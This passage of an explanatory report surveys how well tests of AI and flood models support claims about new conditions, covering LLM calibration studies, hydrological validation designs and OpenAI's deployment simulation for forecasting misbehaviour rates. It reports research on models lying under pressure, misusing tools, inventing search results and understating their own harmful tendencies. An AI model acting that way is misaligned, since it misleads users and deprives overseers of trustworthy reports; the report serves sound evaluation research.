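If a model solves a problem on 70% of attempts and its confidence is always 70%, its expected response score is 0.21. The randomness of its answers accounts for all of this, since μ(1 − μ) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so its capability score is zero, the best possible. A perfect response score would require confidence of 100% on the successful attempts and 0% on the others.

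A doctor deciding whether to act on an answer needs the chance that this answer is right, while a hospital deciding whether to let the model handle such questions at all needs μ. Using the wrong quantity can lead to large errors. If a model solves a problem on 30% of attempts, it has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts, but someone who knew only that the first attempt failed might put the chance at zero. Yang and colleagues predicted whether Qwen3-8B would solve each of 500 mathematics problems within 64 attempts. Predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for predictions from a linear probe that estimated μ.

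### Hard questions and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right only 79% of the time. The overconfidence came from the harder material, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. Most of the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

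Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and an age that the person has reached. It guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability:

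P = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summed over every age i from (guess − r) to (guess + r)

Here r is the permitted error in years, Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The tables give the true probability that each guess is correct, so testers can compare confidence with that probability instead of with a single chance outcome.

The models were overconfident when the guess had to be within one year (average confidence 34.2%, true probability 9.6%) and underconfident when it had to be within 20 years (average confidence 80.5%, true probability 92.0%). Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

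Because of this effect, a single figure for overconfidence depends on the mix of questions. With equal numbers of one-year and 20-year questions, these models would be overconfident by about 6.5 percentage points. With three 20-year questions for every one-year question, they would be underconfident by about 2.5 points. A model that looks well calibrated on a balanced test will therefore probably be overconfident on harder work.

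Some models adjusted to difficulty much better than others:

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (best possible: 56.8%) | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated figures that were multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

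The reasoning and chat models guessed almost equally well, so the difference lies in their stated confidence. At one extreme, Claude Haiku 3 stated nearly the same confidence however hard the question was. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, but this comparison doesn't prove that reasoning is the cause. The prompts also asked the chat models to reason step by step, and several of those models were smaller or older. The models may also have seen the life tables in training, which would make LifeEval easier than questions whose true probabilities are unpublished.

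ffrench-Constant and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because their 15 models include GPT-5 at three settings of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high setting. Some extra reasoning seems to have helped, though the difference between the last two is within the variation from run to run.

Their benchmark also shows that overconfidence is not universal. It has 50 questions each on spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of single words from books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25% confidence, the right figure for a blind guess among four options, but they were right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.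 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had an ECE of 0.344, the worst of the 15. Nearly all of its stated confidences were close to 25% or above 80%, and it was right on only 55% of the questions.

### When stated confidence carries no information

Both of those studies used stated confidence and mostly short answers. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from 12 open models, and found that stated confidence was almost useless. The models repeatedly gave a few high figures, which had no visible relation to accuracy in models without special reasoning training. P(True) was close to 1 for many models regardless of the answer, and multiplying the confidences of individual tokens gave values near zero for nearly every long answer. Agreement among ten answers was the only well-calibrated measure.

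The choice of model probably explains much of the conflict with the other two studies. Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's open reasoning models, gpt-oss, gave somewhat more informative figures than the rest. Yang and colleagues tested one of them, gpt-oss-20b, and found that its stated confidence was among the best of the methods they compared. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, did much worse. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it was right 3% of the time. Its stated chance of success was off by an average of 55 percentage points, and its Brier score was worse than random numbers between 0 and 1 would have produced.

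Calibration also depends on the task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could judge an author's age from their writing. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed considerably between models, so a stated confidence level mostly reflected which model gave it.

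Agreement between attempts is less reliable for factual recall than for calculation, because a model that has learned a false fact will tend to repeat it. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of attempts on trivia questions from 5 to 20, gpt-oss-20b's capability score worsened from 0.127 to 0.141 (lower is better). Adding attempts cannot reveal an error that they all share, and the same is true of adding copies to an ensemble.

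### What training does to confidence

Early results were encouraging. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and a related measure, P(IK), which is the model's estimate, before answering, of the probability that it knows the answer. They concluded that large language models mostly know what they know. There is good reason to expect this of a base model, one trained only to predict text, because its training minimises the log score, which rewards token probabilities that match the true frequencies.

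Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This training rewards the model for its answers rather than for the accuracy of its probabilities. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that token probabilities were less well calibrated after this training, and Katherine Tian and colleagues found that asking such a model to state its confidence as a number could give better calibrated estimates than reading its token probabilities.

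Those findings concern older models, but Müller and colleagues found the same damage to calibration in most of the newer families they tested. In a separate experiment with up to 20 models, they compared base models with versions that had been trained further. Many of the further-trained versions put nearly all the probability on one option for almost every question, whether or not that option was correct. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if they all start at 99.9% probability.

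The damage is not inevitable, since Mistral's instruction-following models largely escaped it. Reasoning models differed by developer. In gpt-oss and Mistral's reasoning model Magistral, the probability collapsed onto one option. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their written reasoning, and their token probabilities were often at least as well calibrated as those of the base models. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to test it. Stated confidence in gpt-oss was relatively well calibrated even though its token probabilities were not, so training can damage one measure without damaging the other.

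A controlled experiment suggests that the reward used in training is one cause of poor calibration. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a reward. When the reward depended only on being right, accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, but the ECE of stated confidence also rose, from 0.137 to 0.162. The AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, fell from 0.61 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Another copy, whose reward also depended on the Brier score of its stated confidence, reached the same accuracy with an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.81.

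Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning can also cause overconfidence. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions with known answers, using the ordinary log score. Calibration error was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The log score is a proper score, so it rewards accurate probabilities, but only on the examples it is applied to. Once a model has nearly memorised its training answers, near-certainty gets the best score on them, and the model carries that certainty over to new questions.

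### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers can therefore train a model to be calibrated on questions with known answers. A safety claim about new conditions depends on whether the model stays calibrated when the questions change.

Linear probes often fail this test. Yang and colleagues trained one to predict gpt-oss-20b's success on school mathematics problems, which the model gets right 96% of the time. The probe's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.029 on similar problems but 0.86 on SimpleQA, where the model is right 4% of the time. Predicting 96% for every SimpleQA question would have scored about as badly, so the probe seems to have carried over little more than the model's usual success rate on the training questions. Transfer within mathematics was much better. A probe trained on competition problems scored 0.032 on the school problems.

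Finlay and colleagues tried to do better by having the model state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. During training, the model attempted each problem several times. The reward for the first estimate, which aimed at capability calibration, was 1 − (p − s)², where p is the stated probability and s is the share of those attempts that succeeded. The reward for the second, which aimed at response calibration, was 1 − (p − c)², where c is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if wrong. A third reward, for correct answers, stopped the model from earning credit by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

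They trained on 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested the second figure on three other question sets without further training. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, TriviaQA has general trivia, and SimpleQA has the obscure facts already mentioned. The skill column below compares CALIBER's Brier score with that of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy on each set.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, rewarded only for being right | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER | Skill, CALIBER |
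|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.67 | −2.4 |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.67 | −3.6 |

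Calibration carried over to new tasks to some extent. On every set, CALIBER's ECE was far lower than that of the model rewarded only for being right, even though all the training questions were mathematical. But calibration stayed as good as it was on mathematics in only one case, the 30B model on GPQA. On SimpleQA, the 7B model was right 5% of the time but its average confidence was about 35%, the hard-easy effect again.

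Better calibration also did not always mean better discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, the 7B model's ECE fell from 0.609 to 0.093, but its AUROC was only 0.59. Its skill was slightly negative, meaning that a constant forecast of its actual success rate on GPQA would have scored slightly better. The model's Brier score of 0.246 was still much better than the roughly 0.39 from a constant forecast of the old success rate, 78%. Its confidence was therefore useful only until someone had marked enough GPQA answers to estimate the new rate.

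Another method in the same study shows how a good ECE can mislead. The 30B model trained with it stated its confidence only before answering, and had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, almost the same as CALIBER's. Its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence must have been nearly the same for right and wrong answers. When accuracy fell by 21 percentage points on both GPQA and TriviaQA and by 78 on SimpleQA, its ECE rose to 0.19, 0.18 and 0.76 respectively. A model that said 80% every time would have roughly the same results. A constant forecast is calibrated only while the success rate stays the same, so a low ECE with an AUROC near 0.5 is a warning that calibration will not transfer.

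Good discrimination on the training subject does not guarantee good calibration on other subjects either. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version with the two targets swapped, so that the figure stated before reasoning was trained to match the correctness of one answer, and the figure stated afterwards was trained to match the success rate. For the 7B model, this version was about as good as CALIBER on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.024 and an AUROC of 0.79. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.529, compared with CALIBER's 0.296. Testing on mathematics alone would not have revealed this difference. The experiment covers only two models and one training subject, so it is too early to say that CALIBER's arrangement is generally better.

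The hardest test of current frontier models so far comes from unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, which is fairly good given that it had already excluded the problems it expected to fail on. The model could therefore rank unsolved problems by how likely it was to settle them, but AUROC doesn't measure whether its 70% forecasts came true 70% of the time.

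### Confidence in answers and forecasts of conduct

Good calibration may not be a sign of general self-knowledge. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes calibration as a model's account of its own expected behaviour. But a model that can accurately predict how often it will answer chemistry questions correctly may not be able to predict how often it will help someone make a poison.

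But these are different events, and both can be likely at once. A model that gives working instructions for a poison has answered correctly, and high confidence in that answer would be well calibrated. Calibration on facts also depends on somebody knowing which answers were right, as CALIBER's reward does, and developers rarely have a comparable record of a model's harmful behaviour in real use. Even with such a record, the transfer results give little reason to expect calibration on one subject to hold on another where the event is far rarer. CALIBER's confidence was already several times too high when the success rate fell to 5%, and a safety claim may concern something that happens once in 10,000 conversations. A model that rounds its figures to the nearest 5% cannot distinguish that rate from one in 100.

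There is some evidence that models can report on their own conduct. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models, including some that fine-tuning had made harmful and some that had then been retrained to behave well. Ranking the models by the harmful intentions they reported gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their actual harmfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Such reports could help to identify a badly corrupted model, but a rank correlation, like the AUROC, does not show whether the reported levels are too high or too low.

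Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict how often they would do things such as misuse a tool or lie under pressure, and compared the predictions with what the models did in nine behavioural tests. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" gave predictions just as good as asking it about itself, and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own did. Larger, more capable models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but the improvement did not extend far beyond those predictions, and the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour. The one consistent effect of asking in the first person was that models predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general.

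## Which test designs support a claim about unfamiliar conditions?

A good score on familiar data is weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions, so testers have to choose test cases that differ from the training data in the respect that the safety claim covers. For a flood model, the main designs support these claims:

| Design | Test cases | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | Days drawn at random from the same record as the training data | The model works on other days from the same rivers and years |
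| Later dates | Years after the training data end | It works on the same rivers in the near future, if conditions keep changing at about the same pace |
| Unseen sites | Rivers absent from the training data | It works on similar rivers that have no gauge |
| Withheld extremes | Floods larger than any that the river had in the training data | It works on floods of the sizes tested |
| Graded severity or length | Cases further and further from the training data | It works up to the last level it passed |
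| Synthetic inputs | Invented weather | Its output responds plausibly |
| Mathematical bounds | Every input in a defined set | Its output stays within stated limits on that set |

### Random days and later years

Random hold-out can fail to support even a claim about familiar conditions, because neighbouring days in a river record belong to the same storm. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) describes a related method for 513 US catchments. The method sorts 27 years of days by river flow, pairs the highest with the lowest, and assigns the pairs in turn to the training, test and model-selection sets. Each set then covers the full range of flows, but a week-long flood can have days in all three.

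When days are split at random between the training and test sets, a model may do well on a test day partly because it trained on the day before or after. Testers call this leakage. If half of all days went into the training set, three-quarters of the test days would have at least one neighbouring day in that set.

Splitting by whole years reduces leakage. *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) ranks 20 years by total flow, then puts the wettest and driest years in the training set and the next most extreme pair in the test set. This makes the two sets similar, which suits a claim about ordinary years, but the test set never includes a year wetter than the wettest training year or drier than the driest.

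Testing on later dates is closer to real use. *AIFL* (2026) tests a global LSTM on the years 2021 to 2024 at 2,003 established river gauges. There were too few recent records to hold out some rivers as well, so the test does not cover rivers without gauges. The gauges with recent records were mostly on larger rivers, so the results apply mainly to those. A test on later dates also includes only the changes that occurred in that period, so four years without a major flood provide no evidence about major floods. Replaying recent real conversations through a new language model has the same limitation.

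### Other rivers and other climates

Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed that harder uses of a model should require harder tests. His scheme has four levels, which *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* arranges by whether the river has a gauge and whether the climate is changing:

| | Similar climate | Different climate |
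|---|---|---|
| River with a gauge | Split-sample test: fit the model to one period and test it on another | Differential split-sample test: fit it to a dry period and test it on a wet one, or the reverse |
| River without a gauge | Proxy-basin test: fit it to one river and test it on a neighbour | Proxy-basin differential test: change both the river and the climate |

A hydrologist who wants to support a claim about a drier future would find wet and dry periods in the record, fit the model to a wet one, and test it on a dry one. Comparing the model's error on the dry period with its error on a second wet period shows how much of the error comes from the change in climate.

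That comparison needs a suitable score. In *EvoBench* (2026), every model did worse in dry years than in wet ones, and a transformer had the largest gap, with a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.41 in dry years and 0.55 in wet ones. But NSE measures a model's errors against those from always predicting the average flow, which are smaller in dry years because flow varies less. Part of the gap could therefore appear even if the model's errors were the same size in both.

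Klemeš regarded complete success in his tests as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Note*, add that the contrast between past periods may be far smaller than the change expected in future. They also cite earlier work showing that the result depends on how the hydrologist fits the model, so when a model fails, it is hard to tell whether its structure is at fault.

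A more thorough version fits the model to every ten-year period in turn and tests it on all the others, but this is impractical for models that take a lot of compute to train. Nicolle and colleagues propose a check that needs only one model run covering at least 20 years. They calculate the model's average error for each year, then test whether it is correlated with that year's temperature, rainfall or humidity. A model that overestimates flow more in drier years would fail.

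On 21 French catchments, this check found trends similar to those from the thorough version. However, with only 20 years of data, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the check can easily miss a moderate dependence on climate.

### Withholding the largest floods

Many hydrologists suspected that neural networks would fail on floods larger than those in their training data. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested this on 498 US catchments. They estimated each river's five-year flood, the peak flow that the river has a 20% chance of exceeding in any year. They trained an LSTM only on years when the flow stayed at or below that level and tested it on years with larger floods. Because the LSTM reads 365 days of weather at a time, they removed the year before each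 withheld year from the training data.

The LSTM usually predicted the peaks of the withheld floods better than the other models. The Sacramento model, a traditional model fitted to the same years, lost accuracy faster as floods became rarer. The US government's National Water Model was slightly better than the LSTM for floods expected once in 25 to 100 years. But its developers had calibrated it on data from 2009 to 2013, which fell within the test period, and had not removed large floods. An LSTM designed to conserve water did worse than the ordinary one. Frame and colleagues concluded that the suspicion about neural networks was wrong.

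Their paper carries a corrigendum, so it helps that another team has repeated the design. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) compared an LSTM, the traditional model HBV and a hybrid of the two on 531 US catchments. The LSTM was slightly better for floods up to the 25-year level. For larger floods, whether the LSTM or the hybrid did better depended on the random starting weights. All three models did badly on the rarest floods, with typical errors close to 60% of the observed peak.

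### How both results can be true

These results do not contradict the results from the artificial storms in Switzerland, in which an LSTM's output stopped rising at 60 mm/day. One reason is that Frame and colleagues found LSTMs accurate relative to other models, and a model can be more accurate than others and still make large errors.

A second reason is that they defined an extreme flood separately for each river, while an LSTM trained on many rivers has one output ceiling for all of them. Suppose the ceiling is 84 mm/day. A dry river has a five-year flood of 8 mm/day and a 100-year flood of 25 mm/day, while a wet river has floods of 60 and 120 mm/day. The dry river's 100-year flood is new for that river, but the LSTM has trained on larger floods elsewhere and can predict it. It cannot predict the wet river's 100-year flood, which is above the ceiling. If most rivers are like the dry one,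 the average result will look good.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found this pattern with an LSTM whose predictions had a ceiling of 83.9 mm/day and reached at most 78.9 mm/day. For floods rarer than once in 100 years, the hybrid model was more accurate than the LSTM in a cluster of wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest. Seven of the ten catchments with the highest errors in that cluster had floods above the ceiling. The withheld floods therefore support a claim about floods that are new to a typical river, but the artificial storms show that the claim does not extend to floods of every size on every river.

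Withholding extremes also changes the model under test. A model for real use would be trained on the largest floods too, and leaving them out probably lowers the highest flow it can predict. The deployed model may therefore do better than the test suggests. The design also leaves less data, because the one-year gaps between training and test periods exclude 5,136 of the 18,054 catchment-years (28%).

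Some of the errors may come from the measurements. In two of the largest floods, both in Oregon, more water flowed out of the catchment than the recorded rain had brought in. If the rain record was wrong, no model that conserves water could have matched the flood. Melting snow might also explain the difference.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Both teams grouped floods by the flow the river actually reached, which favours models that exaggerate. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues demonstrated this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance one-third and random noise with variance two-thirds. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast exactly that. The unconditional forecaster always forecast the long-run average, zero. The extremist knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it.

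| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | Weighted score, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

Lower is better in every column. The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but the best on the highest outcomes.

This happens because unpredictable noise contributes a lot to most of the highest outcomes. In this simulation, the perfect forecast is on average one-third of the outcome. When the outcome is 2.1, the perfect forecaster has typically predicted 0.7 and the extremist 3.2, so the extremist's forecast is closer. Similarly, if we judge probability forecasts only on days when a flood occurred, the best strategy is to forecast a 100% chance of flooding every day.

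This caution applies to a result in *EvoBench*. On days when the observed flow was above the 99th percentile, its LSTM's predictions were 34% too low and the National Water Model's 13% too low. Even the best possible forecaster would predict too low on days chosen this way, so part of the 34% comes from how the days were chosen. The gap between the two models is more informative, but a model that overestimated every flow might score better than both on these days.

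One remedy is to group cases by forecast. Outcomes average 1 both when the perfect forecaster predicts 1 and when the extremist predicts 3.5, which makes the extremist's exaggeration obvious. Gallant and Wilson did this when they regrouped their days by predicted flow.

Another remedy is a weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

twCRPS(F, x) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{z ≥ x})² dz

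This score is the ordinary CRPS with a weight w(z) on each threshold z. Setting w to 1 above some flood level and 0 below it restricts the score to forecasts about floods. The score still covers every day, including days without a flood, so false alarms count against the forecaster. The last column of the table uses this score with the weight starting at 1.64, and the extremist ranks last again.

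The weighted score needs a full forecast distribution, and Lerch and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for models that predict a single number. It also gives the perfect and unconditional forecasters nearly the same score, 0.018 and 0.019. In most of their simulations, statistical tests based on weighted scores were no better at detecting the superior forecaster than tests based on ordinary scores. The dilemma is less serious when outcomes are highly predictable, because luck has less influence on which cases are extreme.

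### Harder cases and invented ones

If testers don't know how far conditions will change, they can increase the severity or length of the test cases in steps and see where performance drops. The results support a claim only up to the highest level tested. In the digit-adding task, networks that did well at ten times the training length often failed at greater lengths.

Measuring error as a percentage can hide the drop. A model that never predicts more than 80 mm/day has an error of 20% on a flood of 100 mm/day, 60% on a flood of 200 and 80% on a flood of 400. The percentage levels off because an underestimate cannot be more than 100% too low, even though the shortfall in mm/day keeps growing. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest that this effect helps explain why errors were no higher for floods beyond the 100-year level than for those just below it.

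Synthetic inputs can go well beyond the record, but they have no observed outcomes to compare with the model's output. Testers instead check for behaviour that any real river should show, such as a flow that declines during a drought. The *HydroTuring* benchmark from Li and colleagues contains 37 of these checks. Only 11 work with the publicly released LSTM, because the others need quantities that it does not predict, such as soil moisture. The LSTM failed six of the 11.

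Invented inputs can also break correlations that hold in nature. That LSTM receives fixed facts about the catchment's climate as well as daily weather. In a test of a warmer climate, its response was stronger when Li and colleagues updated those facts to match the new weather. Without the update, the inputs paired a climate with weather that might never occur together on a real river, so a failure on them may not matter in practice. Testers could reduce this problem by using a real storm from a neighbouring valley, along with its temperature and sunshine, instead of changing only the rainfall.

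### Small changes to real inputs

Perturbation tests use inputs close to real data. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026), researchers changed the weather records of 1,347 German catchments by amounts smaller than typical measurement errors. For each day, they worked out whether raising or lowering each input would increase the model's error, then changed it in that direction by 0.2 units, such as 0.2 mm of rain. This approximates the worst case for changes of that size.

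The LSTM's median Kling–Gupta efficiency (1 is perfect) fell from 0.83 to 0.73, and HBV's fell from 0.68 to 0.52. The LSTM's score also fell less than HBV's in catchments where the two models had started with similar scores. Both models' errors increased most in dry catchments.

This is useful evidence that small gauge errors will not usually cause wild predictions, but it does not extend to large changes. The predicted flow changed roughly in proportion to the size of the perturbation within the small range tested, but the researchers note that LSTMs eventually saturate. An LSTM close to saturation hardly responds to extra rain, so it could look very robust on the days when it is least able to predict a flood. The researchers also point out that a model that always predicted zero flow would be perfectly robust. They don't know how the real rivers would have responded to the changed weather,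 so they can't tell how much sensitivity is right.

### What mathematics can guarantee

Formal verification covers every change within a set, rather than only the particular changes a perturbation test tries. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start with a real input sequence and allow each step to change by up to a chosen amount. Their program calculates a range of possible values for every unit and carries these ranges forward from step to step. It replaces curves such as tanh with straight lines above and below them, which makes the calculation manageable but the ranges wider than necessary. If the lowest possible score for the network's chosen category is above the highest possible score for every other category, no permitted change can alter the answer.

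When the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the program splits one unit's range in two and works through each half. Errors in the ranges accumulate over the sequence, so splitting helps less with long inputs. In tests of a 16-unit network on images presented as sequences, the simpler method failed on all 50 examples at some size of change. Splitting succeeded on 35 of them with eight-step sequences, but on only 16 with 32-step sequences.

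The program's guarantee is sound for any example it certifies, but the network may also be robust on examples the program does not certify. Lin and Hong's largest LSTM had 32 units and read seven steps, whereas a flood model may have 256 units and read 365 days.

The guarantee also establishes only that the network's answer will stay the same. That answer may be wrong, because Lin and Hong did not exclude examples that the network had misclassified. The guarantee covers only small changes to known inputs, so it could not cover a storm twice as large as any on record. The LSTM output ceiling, by contrast, holds for every possible input.

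*LSTM Neural Networks* (Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues, 2019) offers two guarantees about whole sequences, one of which is a condition on an LSTM's weights. If the weights meet it, the influence of the initial state fades and bounded inputs cannot make the state grow without limit. The condition is strict because it keeps every forget gate below two-thirds, so the forget gates carry less than 2% of a value in the cell state through ten steps. A flood model that has to retain information about winter snow until spring would probably not meet the condition, although it might still be stable.

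Their other guarantee is statistical. Random input sequences go into the LSTM, and the largest output becomes the bound. To be confident that at most a share ε of new sequences will exceed it, with a chance β of being wrong, the tester needs

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

sequences. For ε = 1% and β = one in a million, N is 2,964. Bonassi and colleagues applied this to a five-unit LSTM that models the acidity of a chemical tank. The bound holds only for new sequences drawn at random in the same way as the old ones, so this guarantee, like conformal prediction, does not survive a distribution shift.

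### Choices that can spoil any design

Even a well-chosen test set loses its value if developers use it to choose the model. Suppose they test 200 equally good versions, and each version's measured accuracy has an independent standard error of two percentage points. The highest-scoring version will look about 5.5 points better than it is. The German perturbation study avoided this by trying 200 settings on data from 2001 to 2010 and keeping data from 2011 to 2020 for the final test.

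Testers should also choose the score and the reference forecast before they see the results. In *EvoBench*, the LSTM beats the National Water Model on NSE (0.674 against 0.644) but loses on peak-day bias, so a tester who chose the score afterwards could decide which model won. Seibert (2001), in *On the need for benchmarks in hydrological modelling*, made a related complaint about hydrologists who call a model's accuracy "acceptable", which can be quite subjective.

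The number of test cases can also mislead. Frame and colleagues had 84 catchment-years with floods beyond the 100-year level, but a single storm can flood several catchments. If n floods come in groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent floods. With 84 floods in groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 34. Testers can allow for this by resampling whole storms when they calculate confidence intervals. To compare two models, they should take the difference in score on each storm and resample those differences, since both models face the same storms. They should also train each model several times. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that, for the rarest floods, the gap between the LSTM and the hybrid was smaller than the variation between training runs.

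Finally, testers should report the worst group's results alongside the average, because an average over hundreds of rivers can hide a cluster of failures like the one in the Pacific Northwest. But the worst of many groups will look bad partly by chance. If a model misses 10% of floods everywhere and testers divide the results into 50 regions with 20 independent floods each, there is an 89% chance that at least one region will show a miss rate of 25% or more. Testers should define the groups in advance, report a confidence interval for each, and collect new data from the worst one before concluding that the model is unsafe there.

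## Can tests before release predict how often a language model will misbehave?

A developer can predict how often a new language model will misbehave by replaying recent conversations through it, then check the prediction once people are using the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method at OpenAI to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared their predictions with the rates after release.

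### From old conversations to a forecast

Most safety tests use prompts that testers wrote for the purpose or chose because earlier models had failed on them. A failure rate on such prompts says little about how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Deployment simulation starts from ordinary conversations instead:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
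2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a definition of each kind, and have another language model, the grader, label the replies. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations that ChatGPT users had with four reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Eleven of the 20 categories were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

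The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote the earlier ones, so the simulation cannot show how a conversation develops when the new model writes every reply. In early trials, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### When the team fixed its predictions

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

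The forecasts were compared with two other methods. The first, "no change", predicts that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. Weather forecasters call this method persistence. The second uses challenging prompts, conversations where earlier models misbehaved. It converts a model's failure rate on those prompts into a predicted rate in real use, based on how the two rates were related in three earlier models. It covers only nine categories of misbehaviour.

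After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes, one in the challenging-prompts estimates and one in the "no change" forecast. Both had made the simulation look better than it was. The table gives the p-values for the claim that the simulation is more accurate than each rival. A small value supports the claim.

| Version of the analysis | Against "no change" | Against challenging prompts |
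|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues released the paper in June and a revision in July that corrects some wording but has the same figures and tables. Both versions report the failure to beat "no change", but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, omits it. The summary also calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered without mentioning the April update, and compares the simulation with the alternatives only on the categories that changed most.

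### How much skill the forecasts had

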